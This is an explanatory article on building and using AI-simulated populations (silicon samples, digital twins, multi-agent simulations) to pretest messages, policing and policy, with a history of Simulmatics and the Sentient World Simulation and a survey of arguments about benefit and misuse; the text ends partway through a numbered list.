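# Testing propaganda, policing and policy on AI-simulated populations

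## How simulated populations are built and used for testing

A simulated population is a set of AI-generated respondents whose make-up matches that of a real population. If the simulation works, their answers match too. Each respondent is produced by a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which is given a written description of one person and told to answer as that person. The description, called a persona, covers details such as age, region, views and perhaps a life story. Whoever runs the simulation can question thousands of respondents in an afternoon. Researchers often call the respondents a silicon sample, and a survey that uses an ordinary questionnaire on them is called a synthetic survey.

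A pretest is a trial of a message, tactic or policy before its real use. Advertisers and political campaigns ran pretests on focus groups and small panels long before AI, and simulated people now take the place of the panel. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), marketing researchers have proposed silicon samples, or sets of simulated respondents, mainly for pilots and first trials of wording. Uplift is the power that simulation gives a user beyond what polls, focus groups and experiments on real people provide. It may be large, small or nil, depending on how well the simulated answers track real ones.

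### Why a language model can answer as someone else

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), the paper that introduced silicon sampling, uses the example "Can you come", after which a model might give "home" a high probability and "bananas" a low one. Changing "come" to "eat" reverses the order. The program picks one of the probable tokens, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation.

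Developers fit these probabilities to very large collections of writing, most of it from the web. *From Tokens to Agents* (Barolo, 2026) reports that web pages from the Common Crawl archive make up 85.3 per cent of Dolma, an openly published training collection of three trillion tokens. Many kinds of people wrote those pages, so a text that opens with an elderly, poor, liberal woman describing herself shifts the probabilities towards what such women have written. It also shifts them towards what other people have written about such women, which is one way stereotypes get into the model's output.

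Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020, short first-person backstories with lines such as "Politically, I am a strong Republican", then asked for four words describing Democrats or Republicans. Given the backstory of a young, white, upper-class conservative man, the model described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". Given that of an extremely liberal Hispanic man, it described Republicans as "Ignorant", "Racist", "Misogynist" and "Homophobic". The same model can thus express many different biases, depending on the backstory. The researchers hoped to find a property they called algorithmic fidelity, the degree to which the relationships between ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in a model mirror those in real groups of people. They claimed it for groups and explicitly not for individuals.

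Models are limited by their training data, which stop at some date. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with data that ended in September 2024, so on its own it had no information about the months between. Barolo also warns that models struggle with scenarios unlike anything in their training data, such as the outcomes of novel policies, yet those are the policies a government would most like to pretest.

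### Personas from surveys and census tables

The cheapest way to build a simulated population is to start from existing survey data. A short program turns each respondent's record into a paragraph of self-description. Argyle and colleagues did this for 15,626 respondents to the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies, then asked GPT-3 how each would vote, at a total cost of $75.

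Builders can also generate people who never existed. Li, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *MatrAIx*, describe each persona by up to 1,290 attributes and draw the attributes one at a time, in an order that respects which depends on which. Education depends on age, for instance, and proficiency in English depends on first language and region. The chance of a candidate value *v* is proportional to a product of three terms:

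π(v) × r(v) × m(v)

Here π is how common the value is in the whole population, and r raises or lowers that figure based on the attributes already drawn. The factor m is zero for impossible people, such as a native English speaker who knows no English, which removes them, and one for everyone else, including unusual people.

Personas of this kind suit short questions about how groups divide, such as what share of rural pensioners would support a measure or which of ten slogans young men prefer. They cost so little to run that nobody needs to ration the questions. But whoever runs the survey must make choices that pollsters never face. *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) identifies four that can each change the result: the model, its temperature (a setting for how random the choice of each token is) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail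 in the persona, and the way the answer scale is presented. Using more computation does not solve the problem. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compared a quick and a slow way of running personas on GPT 5.4. The quick way did at least as well, and both diverged meaningfully from the human samples.

### Matching a population to the census

People who answer surveys differ from the population at large, so the builder has to correct the mix, usually by weighting the respondents. A respondent with a weight of 1.6 counts as 1.6 people. Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey, of whom 40 per cent are under 50 and 55 per cent live in cities, while the census figures for adults are 58 and 64 per cent. The builder chooses weights that make the sample's shares match the census.

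| Group | Respondents | Weight | Weighted number | Share answering yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50, city | 250 | 1.6 | 400 | 60% |
| Under 50, countryside | 150 | 1.2 | 180 | 50% |
| 50 or over, city | 300 | 0.8 | 240 | 40% |
| 50 or over, countryside | 300 | 0.6 | 180 | 30% |
| All | 1,000 | | 1,000 | 43.5% before weighting, 48% after |

The program finds the weights by adjusting for age and location in turn. It first multiplies everyone under 50 by 580/400 and everyone else by 420/600, which corrects the age totals but leaves 572.5 city-dwellers instead of the census figure of 640. Multiplying the city-dwellers by 640/572.5 and the rest by 360/427.5 corrects this but raises the number under 50 to about 588, when it should be 580. The program repeats the two steps until both sets of totals match the census, which gives the weights in the table. The builder then draws personas in proportion,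 taking 400 from the top row, 180 from the next, and so on.

Transport and energy planners use similar procedures to simulate whole cities. *A General Framework to Forecast the Adoption of Novel Products* (2021) expanded 1,495 survey respondents into 421,223 simulated households for Nashville, matching totals for both household traits, such as income and number of cars, and personal traits, such as age and education. To model home energy use in Newcastle, *Design of policy digital twins incorporating multi-level agent based modelling* (2026) drew people from a British household survey and placed them in neighbourhoods so that the totals for each small area matched the 2021 census.

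What weighting can and cannot repair is clearest in a formula. Write B for a person's background and V for an answer, such as a vote. The share of the population giving that answer is

P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B)

with the sum running over all backgrounds. Weighting corrects P(B), the mix of people. The other term, the chance that someone of a given background gives the answer, comes from the language model, and no census table can correct it. A silicon sample can match the country perfectly on age, sex and region and still be wrong in every row. Even the mix is right only for the totals that the builder chose. The public MatrAIx release aims at four of them (age, region, gender identity, and urban or rural residence), and Li and colleagues call the result a best-effort match that does not extend to combinations of all 1,290 attributes.

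### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from data about one identifiable real person. Building one requires hours of material from that person. For *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025) asked 2,058 Americans 500 questions over four sittings, covering personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and a set of classic psychology experiments. Participants spent 2.42 hours on average and earned $37 each, or about $76,000 in total for those who finished. The last sitting repeated the earlier experiments, and people reproduced their own answers with about 82 per cent accuracy. A twin is better judged against that figure than against 100 per cent, since people do not always give the same answer twice.

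To run the twin, researchers put the person's answers in the prompt before the new question. In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), these prompts contain about 128,000 characters per person, or roughly 32,000 tokens at four characters per token. The backstories in the GPT-3 voting study averaged 80 tokens, so each question to a twin can require the model to process several hundred times as much text.

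Researchers can build simulated people from interviews instead of questionnaires. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for about two hours each. They paid each participant $60 for the first round and $30 for a follow-up. *InterviewSim* (2026) avoids that expense by using public archived interviews, which also removes the step at which a researcher would ask the person's permission.

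Twins are attractive because they might distinguish people whom a demographic table groups together, such as two 45-year-old nurses from the same town who disagree about nearly everything. A panel of twins can also answer new questions indefinitely, without fatigue or further payment. However, every twin leaves something out. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes twins as lossy by design and requires only that a twin behave as a similar person might have.

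### Models trained on records of behaviour

Fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the language model itself. Engineers continue training a finished model on records of people's actual choices, adjusting its internal numbers so that it assigns those choices a higher probability. *Synthetic Personalities* cites a 2025 project that fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, on 10 million choices made by more than 60,000 participants in 160 psychology experiments.

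More recently, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *S²-MAS*, trained a small model, YN-mini, on 2.93 million survey answers and household records about income, saving, borrowing and spending. They tested it on people who were not in its training data. On a matched set of 14,441 answers, YN-mini predicted 74.7 per cent correctly, compared with 69.3 per cent for OpenAI's far larger GPT-6 Astra, which had no such training.

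Collecting the records and training the model are the expensive parts. A small model is then very cheap to run. YN-mini made 24 million simulated choices in just under four hours on 14 graphics processors, which would probably cost a few hundred dollars at most at ordinary rental prices. A model of this kind is best at questions that resemble its training records, such as whether a household will borrow for a large purchase. On other questions, it may do worse than the model it started from. Park and colleagues, who fine-tuned an open model on their own participants' data, caution that the technique can weaken performance on tasks that aren't in the training set.

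### Simulated people who interact

In all the constructions so far each respondent answers alone. A multi-agent simulation lets the simulated people affect one another over time. The model for most later work is a small town called Smallville, which Park, Morris and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Agents*, populated with 25 characters running on ChatGPT. Each character began as one paragraph of description. Since a language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, the researchers added three components:

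- A memory stream records everything a character observes, in plain sentences. Before each action the program retrieves the entries that score highest on recency, importance and relevance to the situation.
- Reflection prompts the model at intervals to draw general conclusions from recent entries (that a neighbour cares about music, for example) and stores them as further memories.
- Planning produces an outline of the day, breaks it into smaller actions, and revises it when something happens.

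The researchers then had one character plan to run for mayor and another plan a Valentine's Day party. No other character knew of either plan at first. After two simulated days, 8 of the 25 characters had heard of the candidacy and 13 had heard of the party, and 5 of the 12 invited guests turned up. The researchers had not scripted how the news spread or who attended.

To test a message, a builder can simulate a social network instead of a town. This requires personas and a plausible list of who follows whom. In each round, the program gives the model a handful of posts and the memories of each simulated user, then records whether the output is a reply, a repost or nothing. Those reactions determine what appears in the next round. The simulation can address questions that a survey cannot, such as how far a rumour spreads, whether a correction spreads as far, and what happens to a slogan once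 opponents start mocking it.

It is also the most expensive method per agent, because every simulated hour takes many calls to the model. Simulating 25 agents for two days in Smallville cost thousands of dollars. Prices have since fallen steeply for simple actions. When Li and colleagues timed OASIS, a platform for simulating social media, 1,000 agents running on YN-mini each made one choice in 7.45 seconds, though this is a much smaller task than simulating two days of conversations that agents remember.

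Smallville's evaluation measured whether the characters were believable, which is a looser standard than whether a real town would behave that way. The characters were also too agreeable, which makes them poorly suited to testing what people will refuse. The party's host rarely turned down a suggestion, however far from her own interests, and she gradually adopted other characters' interests. Park and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training that makes chatbots polite and cooperative.

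### A worked example: two vaccination reminders

Suppose a health service wants more people to book flu vaccinations. Version A of its reminder reads "Your flu vaccination is due. Please book an appointment." Version B adds "We have set a dose aside for you." All the figures in this example are invented.

The service builds 1,000 personas that match the census totals for its district by age, sex and neighbourhood. A program randomly assigns 500 of them to each version of the reminder, so apart from the message, the two groups differ only by chance. It sends the language model each persona's description and the reminder, and asks for a yes or no answer on whether the persona will book within two weeks. Each persona gets a separate conversation, so no answer can influence another. In group A, 210 personas (42 per cent) answer yes, compared with 240 (48 per cent) in group B.

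The treatment effect is the average difference a message or measure makes, compared with a group that did not receive it. Here both groups received a reminder, so the difference of 6 percentage points estimates the effect of the extra sentence alone. Some of that difference could be due to chance. With 500 answers in each group, the usual 95 per cent margin of error is about 6.2 points either way, so the true difference could be anywhere from roughly zero to 12 points.

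The remedy with real people would be a bigger and more expensive trial, but the service can run 100,000 personas instead. If the difference holds, the interval shrinks to between 5.4 and 6.6 points. Newcomers are most likely to go wrong in interpreting this narrow interval. It estimates how the *model* would respond on average if the service kept drawing personas in the same way, but it doesn't measure how far the model's responses are from those of people in the district.

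That distance has two parts. Opinion fidelity is how closely simulated answers match what the real people think now. Response fidelity is how closely simulated changes match the changes that a message or measure causes in real people. A simulation can have one without the other. If a field trial found that 42 per cent of real patients would book after version A and 43 per cent after version B, the simulation would have had excellent opinion fidelity and poor response fidelity. If the real figures were 30 and 36 per cent, the reverse would hold, but the service would still have learned what it wanted to know, because response fidelity is what matters for pretesting.

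Simulations can overstate the size of effects. Park and colleagues ran five published experiments with human participants and with simulations of the same people on Claude Opus 5.5. Personas with only demographic details overstated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and twins with full interviews and surveys by 4.9. Five experiments are few, and none concerned vaccination, but if similar factors applied to the reminder, the 6 points would shrink to about 1. Saying yes to a question is also easier than going to a clinic. The result is therefore best used as a reason to include version B in a small trial with real patients.

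### Persuasion, manipulation and social control

The procedure is the same whatever the message is for, so the different purposes need separate names. Persuasion changes what people believe or do by giving them information, reasons or appeals that they can recognise and weigh. Manipulation works by deceiving people or exploiting a weakness, and typically stops working once they see how it operates. Philosophers disagree about where to draw the line, but the reminder illustrates the difference. Version B is persuasion if the clinic really has set a dose aside and manipulation if it has not, and the pretest would show the same 6 points in either case. An influence operation is an organised and often covert campaign to change what a target population believes or does, and it may use both persuasion and manipulation.

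Social control means steering or restraining a population's behaviour through rules, surveillance, policing or the threat of them. A test of social control could replace the two reminders with two letters threatening different fines, or with two ways of policing a march. Researchers would still create personas, assign them at random to one version, ask what each person would do, and calculate the average difference. It is much less clear whether the answers would be as trustworthy, because the model has to reproduce fear and defiance as well as taste.

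### The scale reached in 2026

MatrAIx, published in August 2026, contains 8.3 billion persona records, about one for every person alive. A record becomes a simulated respondent only when someone pairs it with a language model and a task, and Li and colleagues report 18,189 such trials. The public release holds about a million personas, of which 599,847 derive from real people's data. More than half of those come from Wikipedia biographies, and most of the rest come from Amazon reviewers, a survey of software developers and the US General Social Survey. The builders added 400,000 synthetic records to bring the mix closer to that of the world population.

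In a check of 400 trials, Claude Opus 4.8 displayed or suppressed an assigned trait as instructed in 91.5 per cent of cases. This measures how well the model follows a description, and its own habits sometimes overrode the instructions. In desktop and mobile apps, personas instructed to be impolite stayed polite in all five trials. GPT-5.6 did not produce a long-winded persona in any of 20 attempts. A more serious problem for pretesting is that the choice of model affected results far more than the choice of personas. On one product page, the share of personas picking a paid plan ranged from 23.2 to 93.9 per cent across Claude Opus 4.8, GPT 5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 given identical personas, and adding more personas would not narrow that range.

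S²-MAS, last revised in November 2026, holds 500 million synthetic household personas. In the run, 12 million of them each faced a purchase decision under two credit limits. No field experiment could arrange for the same household to decide under both. Although the paper's title includes "multi-agent", the households in this run did not interact. The personas in MatrAIx do not interact either, because every trial is independent.

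YN-mini, the model used in the run, predicted 74.6 per cent of held-out survey answers. Always guessing the most common answer to each question would have scored 71.8 per cent. In the population run, every one of the 2,364,307 households headed by someone aged 65 or over put off the purchase under both credit limits. Li and colleagues want this uniformity checked against real demand before anyone relies on it. In a smaller trial, raising the purchase goal and credit limit increased average spending by 17,148 yuan when the questions were in English and by 1,194 yuan when they were in Chinese. The model and the households' finances were the same in both languages.

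They also simulated how 1,060 real urban households would respond to China's 2018 income tax cut. YN-master-9B, the model that came closest to the households' actual spending for the year, predicted that they would spend about 904 yuan less in response to a gain of 221 yuan. A sister model, YN-Lite-4B, predicted that they would spend 503 yuan more.

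## Computer-simulated voters before language models, 1959 to the 2000s

In February 1959 Ed Greenfield, a New York advertising man, founded a company to test political messages on simulated voters. He called it the Simulmatics Corporation, from "simulation" and "automatic", and staffed it with social scientists. The most prominent was Ithiel de Sola Pool of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), who had studied Nazi and communist propaganda during the Second World War. The firm lasted about eleven years, during which it advised a presidential campaign, did research on villagers in Vietnam and studied riots in American cities. These projects cover most of the uses now proposed for simulated populations.

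Pool described the voter simulation in the 1964 book *Candidates, Issues, and Strategies*, written with the psychologist Robert Abelson and the political scientist Samuel Popkin. The historian Jill Lepore, in *IF THEN* (2020), presents the firm as a forerunner of Facebook and of Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that used Facebook data in political campaigns. She also considers most of its computer's output common sense.

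### Four hundred and eighty types of voter

Pool's team built the simulation from about 130,000 existing interviews, taken from Gallup and Roper polls of the preceding decade. They sorted the people interviewed into 480 types by sex, race, religion, party, income and place. One type was "Midwestern, rural, Protestant, lower income, female", an example that getAbstract takes from Lepore's book. A national poll of 1,500 people would include about three people of each type on average, while the combined polls included about 270, though far fewer of the rare types.

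The team also sorted the poll questions into 52 clusters, one for each political issue or attitude, as Pool and Abelson explained in a 1961 journal article, *The Simulmatics Project*. This produced a table with a row for each of the 480 voter types and a column for each cluster. Each of its 24,960 cells recorded how many people of that type had answered questions on that issue, and what shares were for, against and undecided.

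To simulate a state's vote, the researchers estimated how many voters of each type lived there and averaged the types' poll results, weighted by those numbers. Silicon samples use the same calculation, with a language model's answers in place of old polls. The method assumes that people of the same type vote alike in different states, so that a Catholic factory worker in Ohio can stand in for one in Illinois.

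Past poll answers alone could not show how voters would respond to a campaign theme, so the researchers had to write a rule for each type of voter. The most important theme in 1960 was religion, because the Democratic candidate, John F. Kennedy, was Catholic. The researchers assumed that voters whose party and religion favored the same candidate would vote much as they had before. They moved some Protestant Democrats to the Republican, Richard Nixon, according to how much hostility to a Catholic president that type had expressed in polls, and some Catholic Republicans to Kennedy. The table below shows a simplified version with invented figures.

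| Group | Democratic vote if religion is not an issue | Democratic vote if it is the main issue | Share of voters in state X | Share of voters in state Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protestant Democrats | 80% | 60% | 30% | 25% |
| Catholic Republicans | 15% | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| Everyone else | 45% | 45% | 65% | 45% |

State X goes from 54 per cent Democratic to just under 50, and Kennedy loses it. State Y, which has many Catholics, goes from about 45 per cent to just over 50, and he gains it. Both results depend on how far the two groups shift, which in the real simulation depended on rules the researchers had written. *Election Simulation* (1965), a review article on the project, points out that the rule for Protestant Republicans was already biased towards Nixon because it started from their votes in 1956, when Dwight Eisenhower won by a landslide.

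### What the firm told the Democrats

Simulmatics won a trial contract with the Democratic Party in May 1959. Its first report concerned Black voters in Northern cities, many of whom had switched to the Republicans. The firm concluded that the Democrats could win them back only by taking a stronger position on civil rights. Lepore, quoted by Any Good Books (2022), remarks that reaching this conclusion hardly seemed to require behavioural scientists, an IBM computer and $65,000, but arguably did require them.

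The firm gave its better-known advice in August 1960 to Robert Kennedy, the candidate's brother and campaign manager. He wanted to know whether to play down his brother's religion or confront the people who held it against him. Chicago Boyz's *Summer Rerun* (2018) quotes the answer: "Kennedy today has lost the bulk of the votes he would lose". Protestant Democrats had already defected, so the campaign was losing votes over religion without gaining the Catholic and other sympathetic votes that an open fight would bring. The firm estimated that an open fight would lose Kennedy eleven states with 122 electoral votes and win him six with 132.

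That is a net gain of ten electoral votes. Minnesota alone had eleven, so an error in one mid-sized state could have reversed the advice. The reasoning about losses already suffered is more robust than the arithmetic, and a good campaign manager could have reached it without a computer.

Less than three weeks after the report arrived, Kennedy spoke about his faith to Protestant ministers in Houston. He won the election in November.

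### Why a good match did not prove the advice worked

Pool and Abelson compared the simulated result in each Northern state with the real one and reported a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is a perfect match in the pattern and 0 is no relation. This was a respectable result for the time. *Election Simulation* reports that giving more weight to states with more electoral votes did not change the correlation much. The political data behind the estimates ended in October 1958, two years before the vote.

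A correlation measures whether the states rise and fall together in the simulation and in reality, not whether the overall level is right. Adding five points to Kennedy's simulated share in every state would still give a correlation of 0.82. Pollsters estimated the overall level well that year. Time's *Final Returns* reports that George Gallup came within 0.8 percentage points of the popular vote, while the television networks' computers forecast a landslide for Kennedy on election night. The real margin was about 0.2 points.

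Even a perfect prediction of the vote would not show how much the firm's advice helped Kennedy. Religion was already dividing the electorate before his Houston speech, as the firm had told the campaign, so the states might have fallen in much the same order if he had kept quiet. Measuring the speech's effect would require a comparable electorate that never heard about it, and there was none. The election was so close that nearly anything the campaign did could have been decisive, which makes it easy for people to credit whatever they have an interest in promoting.

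It is also doubtful that the report caused the speech. A column published by the Archdiocese of Indianapolis (2017) says Kennedy decided to address the religious issue directly after two reporters got into a private meeting of about 150 Protestant leaders in Washington and published the anti-Catholic discussion. He had already turned religion to his advantage in the West Virginia primary that spring, according to *John F. Kennedy Plays the “Religious Card”*. The JFK Library's *JFK and Religion* records that his advisers on the subject included the speechwriter Ted Sorensen, a cathedral dean and several journalists. He also employed a full-time pollster, Louis Harris.

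The electoral arithmetic was older than the computer simulation. In 1956 Kennedy's supporters circulated a paper, worked out by hand, under the name of John Bailey, a Connecticut party leader. It argued that a Catholic on the ticket could recover lost Catholic votes. Time's *Can a Catholic Win* quotes its calculations for a group of states worth 261 electoral votes. Bailey later claimed that the 1960 election had proved the paper right, according to Political Dictionary's *Bailey Memorandum*. The same result was also taken as confirmation of the simulation.

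Pierre Salinger, a spokesman for the Kennedy campaign, said flatly that it had not used the machine. Sasha Issenberg calls this a lie in his book *The Victory Lab*, according to Chicago Boyz. If Issenberg is right, the campaign read the report and perhaps took comfort from it. The report could still have added almost nothing to Harris's polls and Sorensen's judgment.

### The alarm, and a CIA officer's ambitions

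The public learned of the project after the election, from an article in *Harper's Magazine* that called the computer "the people machine". Its author appeared to be a freelance writer but worked for Simulmatics. The article quoted Harold Lasswell, the Yale political scientist under whom Pool had studied wartime propaganda: "This is the A-bomb of the social sciences." According to Spicer's *The People Machine* (2020), the reaction was almost universal condemnation, because people thought the advantage unfair and disliked the sorting of voters like objects. Greenfield used the publicity to sell shares to the public in 1961. *IF/THEN*, a Computer History Museum notice for a talk by Lepore, describes the project's effect on the election as overstated.

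Eugene Burdick, a political scientist and popular novelist, drew on the alarm in his novel *The 480* (1964). Greenfield had invited him to join Simulmatics at the start, but Burdick had declined, partly on ethical grounds. The firm still gave him access to confidential files because it expected good publicity. In the novel, Republican insiders hire a company called Simulation Enterprises to make a candidate of John Thatch, an engineer famous for defusing a confrontation between Indians and Pakistanis. The company's staff boast that they can predict how people will act in a situation nobody has asked them about. An old party statesman who hears this is disturbed by the thought of unreal people answering invented questions. In an appendix, Burdick printed what he said was Simulmatics' real list of voter types.

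The boast greatly exaggerated the method, which could handle a new situation only if researchers could connect it to old poll questions and write a rule. Burdick's warning therefore depended on the same overestimate of the machine as the firm's advertising.

In *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers* (1962), the CIA officer Orrin Clotworthy imagined how an intelligence service might use such methods. He proposed to "bypass the voter himself". Analysts would look for measurable things that move with political attitudes, such as coffee harvests, refrigerator sales or attendance at bullfights, and continuously feed the data into a computer. He wrote that a single person behaves as erratically as a gas molecule, but a large crowd might follow laws. He wanted to avoid direct questions because he thought it was immensely difficult to get a valid sample of opinion from interviews in an "over policed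 state".

Clotworthy also foresaw something like a digital twin. He thought programmers might store a foreign leader's main experiences and observed reactions in a "stand-in brain", present it with a hypothetical event and get a prediction of his response. He would not bet against this happening by 2000. He added that any discovery about mass behaviour might be kept secret so that only the United States could exploit it. But he saw the weakness of such a scheme. If Yugoslavia's leader learned that analysts were judging his popularity by the country's plum brandy consumption, he could publish false figures.

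### From voters to villagers and rioters

Simulmatics also moved from election campaigns to work on political control in the mid-1960s. Its commercial work included traffic simulation and strategies for selling shampoo and dog food, according to a Business Standard review of Lepore's book, but in most years it also drew income from the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Spicer says the military work was meant to counter insurgencies and keep newly independent countries out of the Soviet camp. One task was to search local newspapers and broadcasts for words that might signal a revolution.

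In 1966 ARPA hired Simulmatics to find out what would win rural South Vietnamese over to the American side. The firm opened an office in Saigon. Few of its researchers spoke Vietnamese, so university students interpreted for them. In a study of local militias, the researchers asked people to make up stories about ambiguous pictures and to place their lives on a ladder from worst to best. They hoped to derive a standard psychological profile of the villager and design propaganda around it. In two provinces the firm also recruited a network of villagers to report in detail on their neighbours' opinions. It collected these reports in a database for judging reactions to American measures.

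This psychological warfare research was hardly simulation in the 1960 sense. Vietnam had no decade of Gallup polls to reuse, so the firm first had to collect data from people who had good reason to be careful about what they told a stranger working for one side in a war. Many of its original staff had refused to go, and their replacements were often less qualified. Complaints about mismanagement accumulated, and in late 1967 ARPA ended all its projects with the firm.

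In the United States, Pool and others at Simulmatics tried to predict where race riots would break out. The Kerner Commission, which President Johnson had set up to investigate the riots of 1967, also paid the firm $221,000 to study news coverage. Staff sorted television footage from 15 cities into categories, punched the results onto cards and counted them by computer. They found that only 4.8 per cent of the content showed rioting. The figure was low largely because they defined rioting narrowly. A burning building counted as a "riot action" only if the film showed somebody setting it alight.

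Interviewers also questioned 567 Black and 191 white residents of seven cities. Black residents tended to say that the media had exaggerated rioters' violence and ignored excessive force by police, while white residents mostly thought the coverage was fair. The study left out radio, an important source of news in Black neighbourhoods. Alvin Spivak, the commission's director of press relations, later said of the firm, "I just felt they didn't know what the hell they were doing". The commission still relied heavily on the study for its chapter on the media.

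Simulmatics closed in 1970. Kramer observes in *History Does Not Compute*, a review of Lepore's book, that the company had promised to make money from predictions and never did. It lost its contracts with ARPA, its most regular customer. Opposition to the Vietnam War made it hard to keep academics, who were its main asset. In 1969 the linguist Noam Chomsky attacked Pool and the firm in print, and Pool gave up the chairmanship of MIT's political science department. Protesters threw petrol bombs at his house. Ethical revulsion certainly hastened the company's end, but it would probably have found other customers if its predictions had reliably made money.

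### The Sentient World Simulation

The US military returned to the idea in the 2000s on a much larger scale. Alok Chaturvedi of Purdue University developed the Sentient World Simulation for US Joint Forces Command, which ran the military's joint experiments at the time. In a 2006 concept paper, Chaturvedi and Tony Cerri described the goal as a synthetic copy of the real world that would continuously recalibrate itself against current information. Officers would be able to test a course of action, including psychological operations, on the copy before trying it in reality.

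Mark Baard reported in *The Register* in 2007 that the command had models of 62 countries. The models of Iraq and Afghanistan were the most detailed, each with about five million nodes representing people and things such as mosques, hospitals and pipelines. The developers based the simulated people's behaviour on theories from economics and psychology, and believed they could predict how individuals and crowds would respond to shortages or televised propaganda.

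The Pentagon closed Joint Forces Command in 2011, and there is no known public comparison of the system's forecasts with later events. Secrecy is part of the reason, but the forecasts are also hard to score. Clotworthy had recommended starting with elections because they give the analyst a regular check on his estimates. Forecasts of unrest in an occupied city have no such check, and if commanders act on a forecast, their action changes what happens next.

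### How the old cases bear on language models

McKelvey's *SimPolitics* (2026), a history of American attempts to simulate elections and foreign affairs, places current promises about AI in a long line of technological fixes for politics. This history is a reason for suspicion, but it can't settle whether the new simulations work, because a language model removes the most obvious limit of Simulmatics's 480 voter types. Simulmatics could test only themes that earlier pollsters had asked about, so two different speeches on religion would have produced the same output, whereas a language-model persona can respond to the exact words of each speech.

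With language models, users can no longer inspect the rule that determines how simulated voters react. In 1960, a sceptical campaign manager could have looked up the assumption that moved Catholic Republicans to Kennedy and insisted on a different one. In a language model, whatever plays that part is spread over billions of internal numbers, so users can judge it only by measuring its response fidelity. Predicting the vote correctly isn't enough, because in 1960 a correct map of the vote left the effect of Kennedy's Houston speech unknown.

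Sales and public alarm are poor substitutes for measuring how well simulations work. ARPA hired Simulmatics for Vietnam because of the reputation it had built with American polls, so armed forces buying simulations again is weak evidence that they work. Burdick's readers feared the power of simulations, but nobody had measured that power.

Governments tend to have the least honest material for building a simulation in the places where they would most like to use one instead of interviews. Clotworthy saw the appeal of simulation in such places in 1962, and the Saigon office ran into the shortage of honest material. Language models can overcome that shortage only if people there have written freely enough for the training data to contain what they think.

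During a civil war, Simulmatics kept files on what Vietnamese villagers thought, using information from their neighbours. These files put the villagers at risk from anyone who might obtain them, even if the firm never predicted anything correctly.

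## Four views of what testing on simulated people will do

Simulmatics's salesmen and Burdick's alarmed readers agreed that the machine worked and disagreed only about whether that was good. The debate over language models has more sides, because many survey researchers doubt that the simulations work, and some political theorists would object to them even if they did. Most of the arguments fall into four views, and many people hold more than one.

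### Public benefit

Joon Sung Park, who led the Smallville study, now runs Simile, a company that sells simulated populations to large firms. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Simulating Humans at Scale*, he says that designers of social networks can't tell how millions of users will behave together until they release the product. If the feed spreads bad feeling, it has already hurt real people by the time the designers find out. In 2022 Park and his colleagues therefore filled a mock online forum with thousands of personas, so that a designer could test its rules before opening it to anyone.

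Governments have the same difficulty, with more at stake. *How AI can transform policymaking* (Gilbert, 2026) describes Transforming Rehabilitation, a £3.7 billion British reform that began in 2014 and put 21 private companies in charge of supervising low- and medium-risk offenders. The Ministry of Justice did not run a pilot. Reoffending figures take two years to arrive, so nobody had early warning that the scheme was failing. The number of offences per reoffender rose by 22 per cent, and ending the contracts early cost taxpayers another £467 million.

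In steps, the argument runs:

1. Governments and firms already act on guesses about how people will respond.
2. When a guess is wrong, real people bear the cost, often before anyone notices.
3. A simulated population can reveal many of these mistakes in advance, and a mistake made on simulated people harms nobody.
4. Simulation is cheap enough to try many more options than anyone could try on real people.

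*Conclusion:* governments and firms should try their decisions on simulated people first.

Few people dispute the first two steps. Mulgan (2026), in *Knowledge Twins*, builds a programme on them. He argues that every part of government rests on some model of what causes what, so ministries should publish their models for others to examine. His "knowledge twins" would hold evidence about causes and effects but no simulated citizens, so his support doesn't extend beyond those two steps.

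On the fourth step, Park says that Simile's customers have been testing five to ten ideas at most, but could test 1,000 ideas on 1,000 sections of the population. His larger hope is a "CERN of human society", after the European particle physics laboratory. He imagines simulations that cost $100 million per run and answer questions such as when bank runs happen or what signals that a democracy is about to collapse.

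The third step is weaker than it looks, because a mistake on simulated people is harmless only while it stays in the simulation. If the simulation wrongly shows that a policy is safe, the public is harmed just as it would have been by a bad guess, and officials may take longer to admit the error because they believe they tested for it. Gilbert's example also supports the argument less than it first appears to. By her account, probation staff had objected, and anybody working in the field could have explained that the scheme would fail because the contracts paid for a result that nobody could measure properly. Asking simulated offenders how they would behave would probably not have exposed that flaw.

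Another of her cases fits better. In 2022 the same ministry told prison staff to stop calling prisoners "residents", saying that soft language had damaged public confidence. Gilbert could find no poll on whether the public had a view about this. A synthetic survey could have given a rough answer in an afternoon, though an ordinary poll would have given a better one within days.

Park distinguishes simulations that converge from those that diverge, which limits the grander hopes for the method. When a simulation converges, small errors don't change the outcome. A simulated social network, for example, always develops a few heavily connected hubs. When a simulation diverges, the outcome might differ each time, as with an election. Park would run such a simulation perhaps 100 times and count the outcomes so that people could prepare for several futures. Simulations of bank runs and collapsing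 democracies seem to diverge. But if a bank fails in 70 runs out of 100, that figure describes only the model, as does the narrow interval for the vaccination reminder.

### Danger through accuracy

A simulation of the crowd at a large event could help organisers find weak points in an evacuation plan, or help an attacker find where a disturbance would do the most harm. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, pair that example with a simulation of a country's immigrants. One government might use it to design better housing and health services, while another might test enforcement operations on it to find the one that would drive out the most people. In each example, the helpful and harmful uses rely on the same simulation but differ in who holds it and what power they have over the people it represents.

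1. A model that predicts how people respond to help also predicts how they respond to pressure or deceit.
2. Its user can search it for whatever message or tactic best moves or subdues a given group.
3. The search is cheap and private. A member of a focus group can walk out or call a journalist, and a persona can't.
4. Some of the people able to run such a search want to manipulate or control others.

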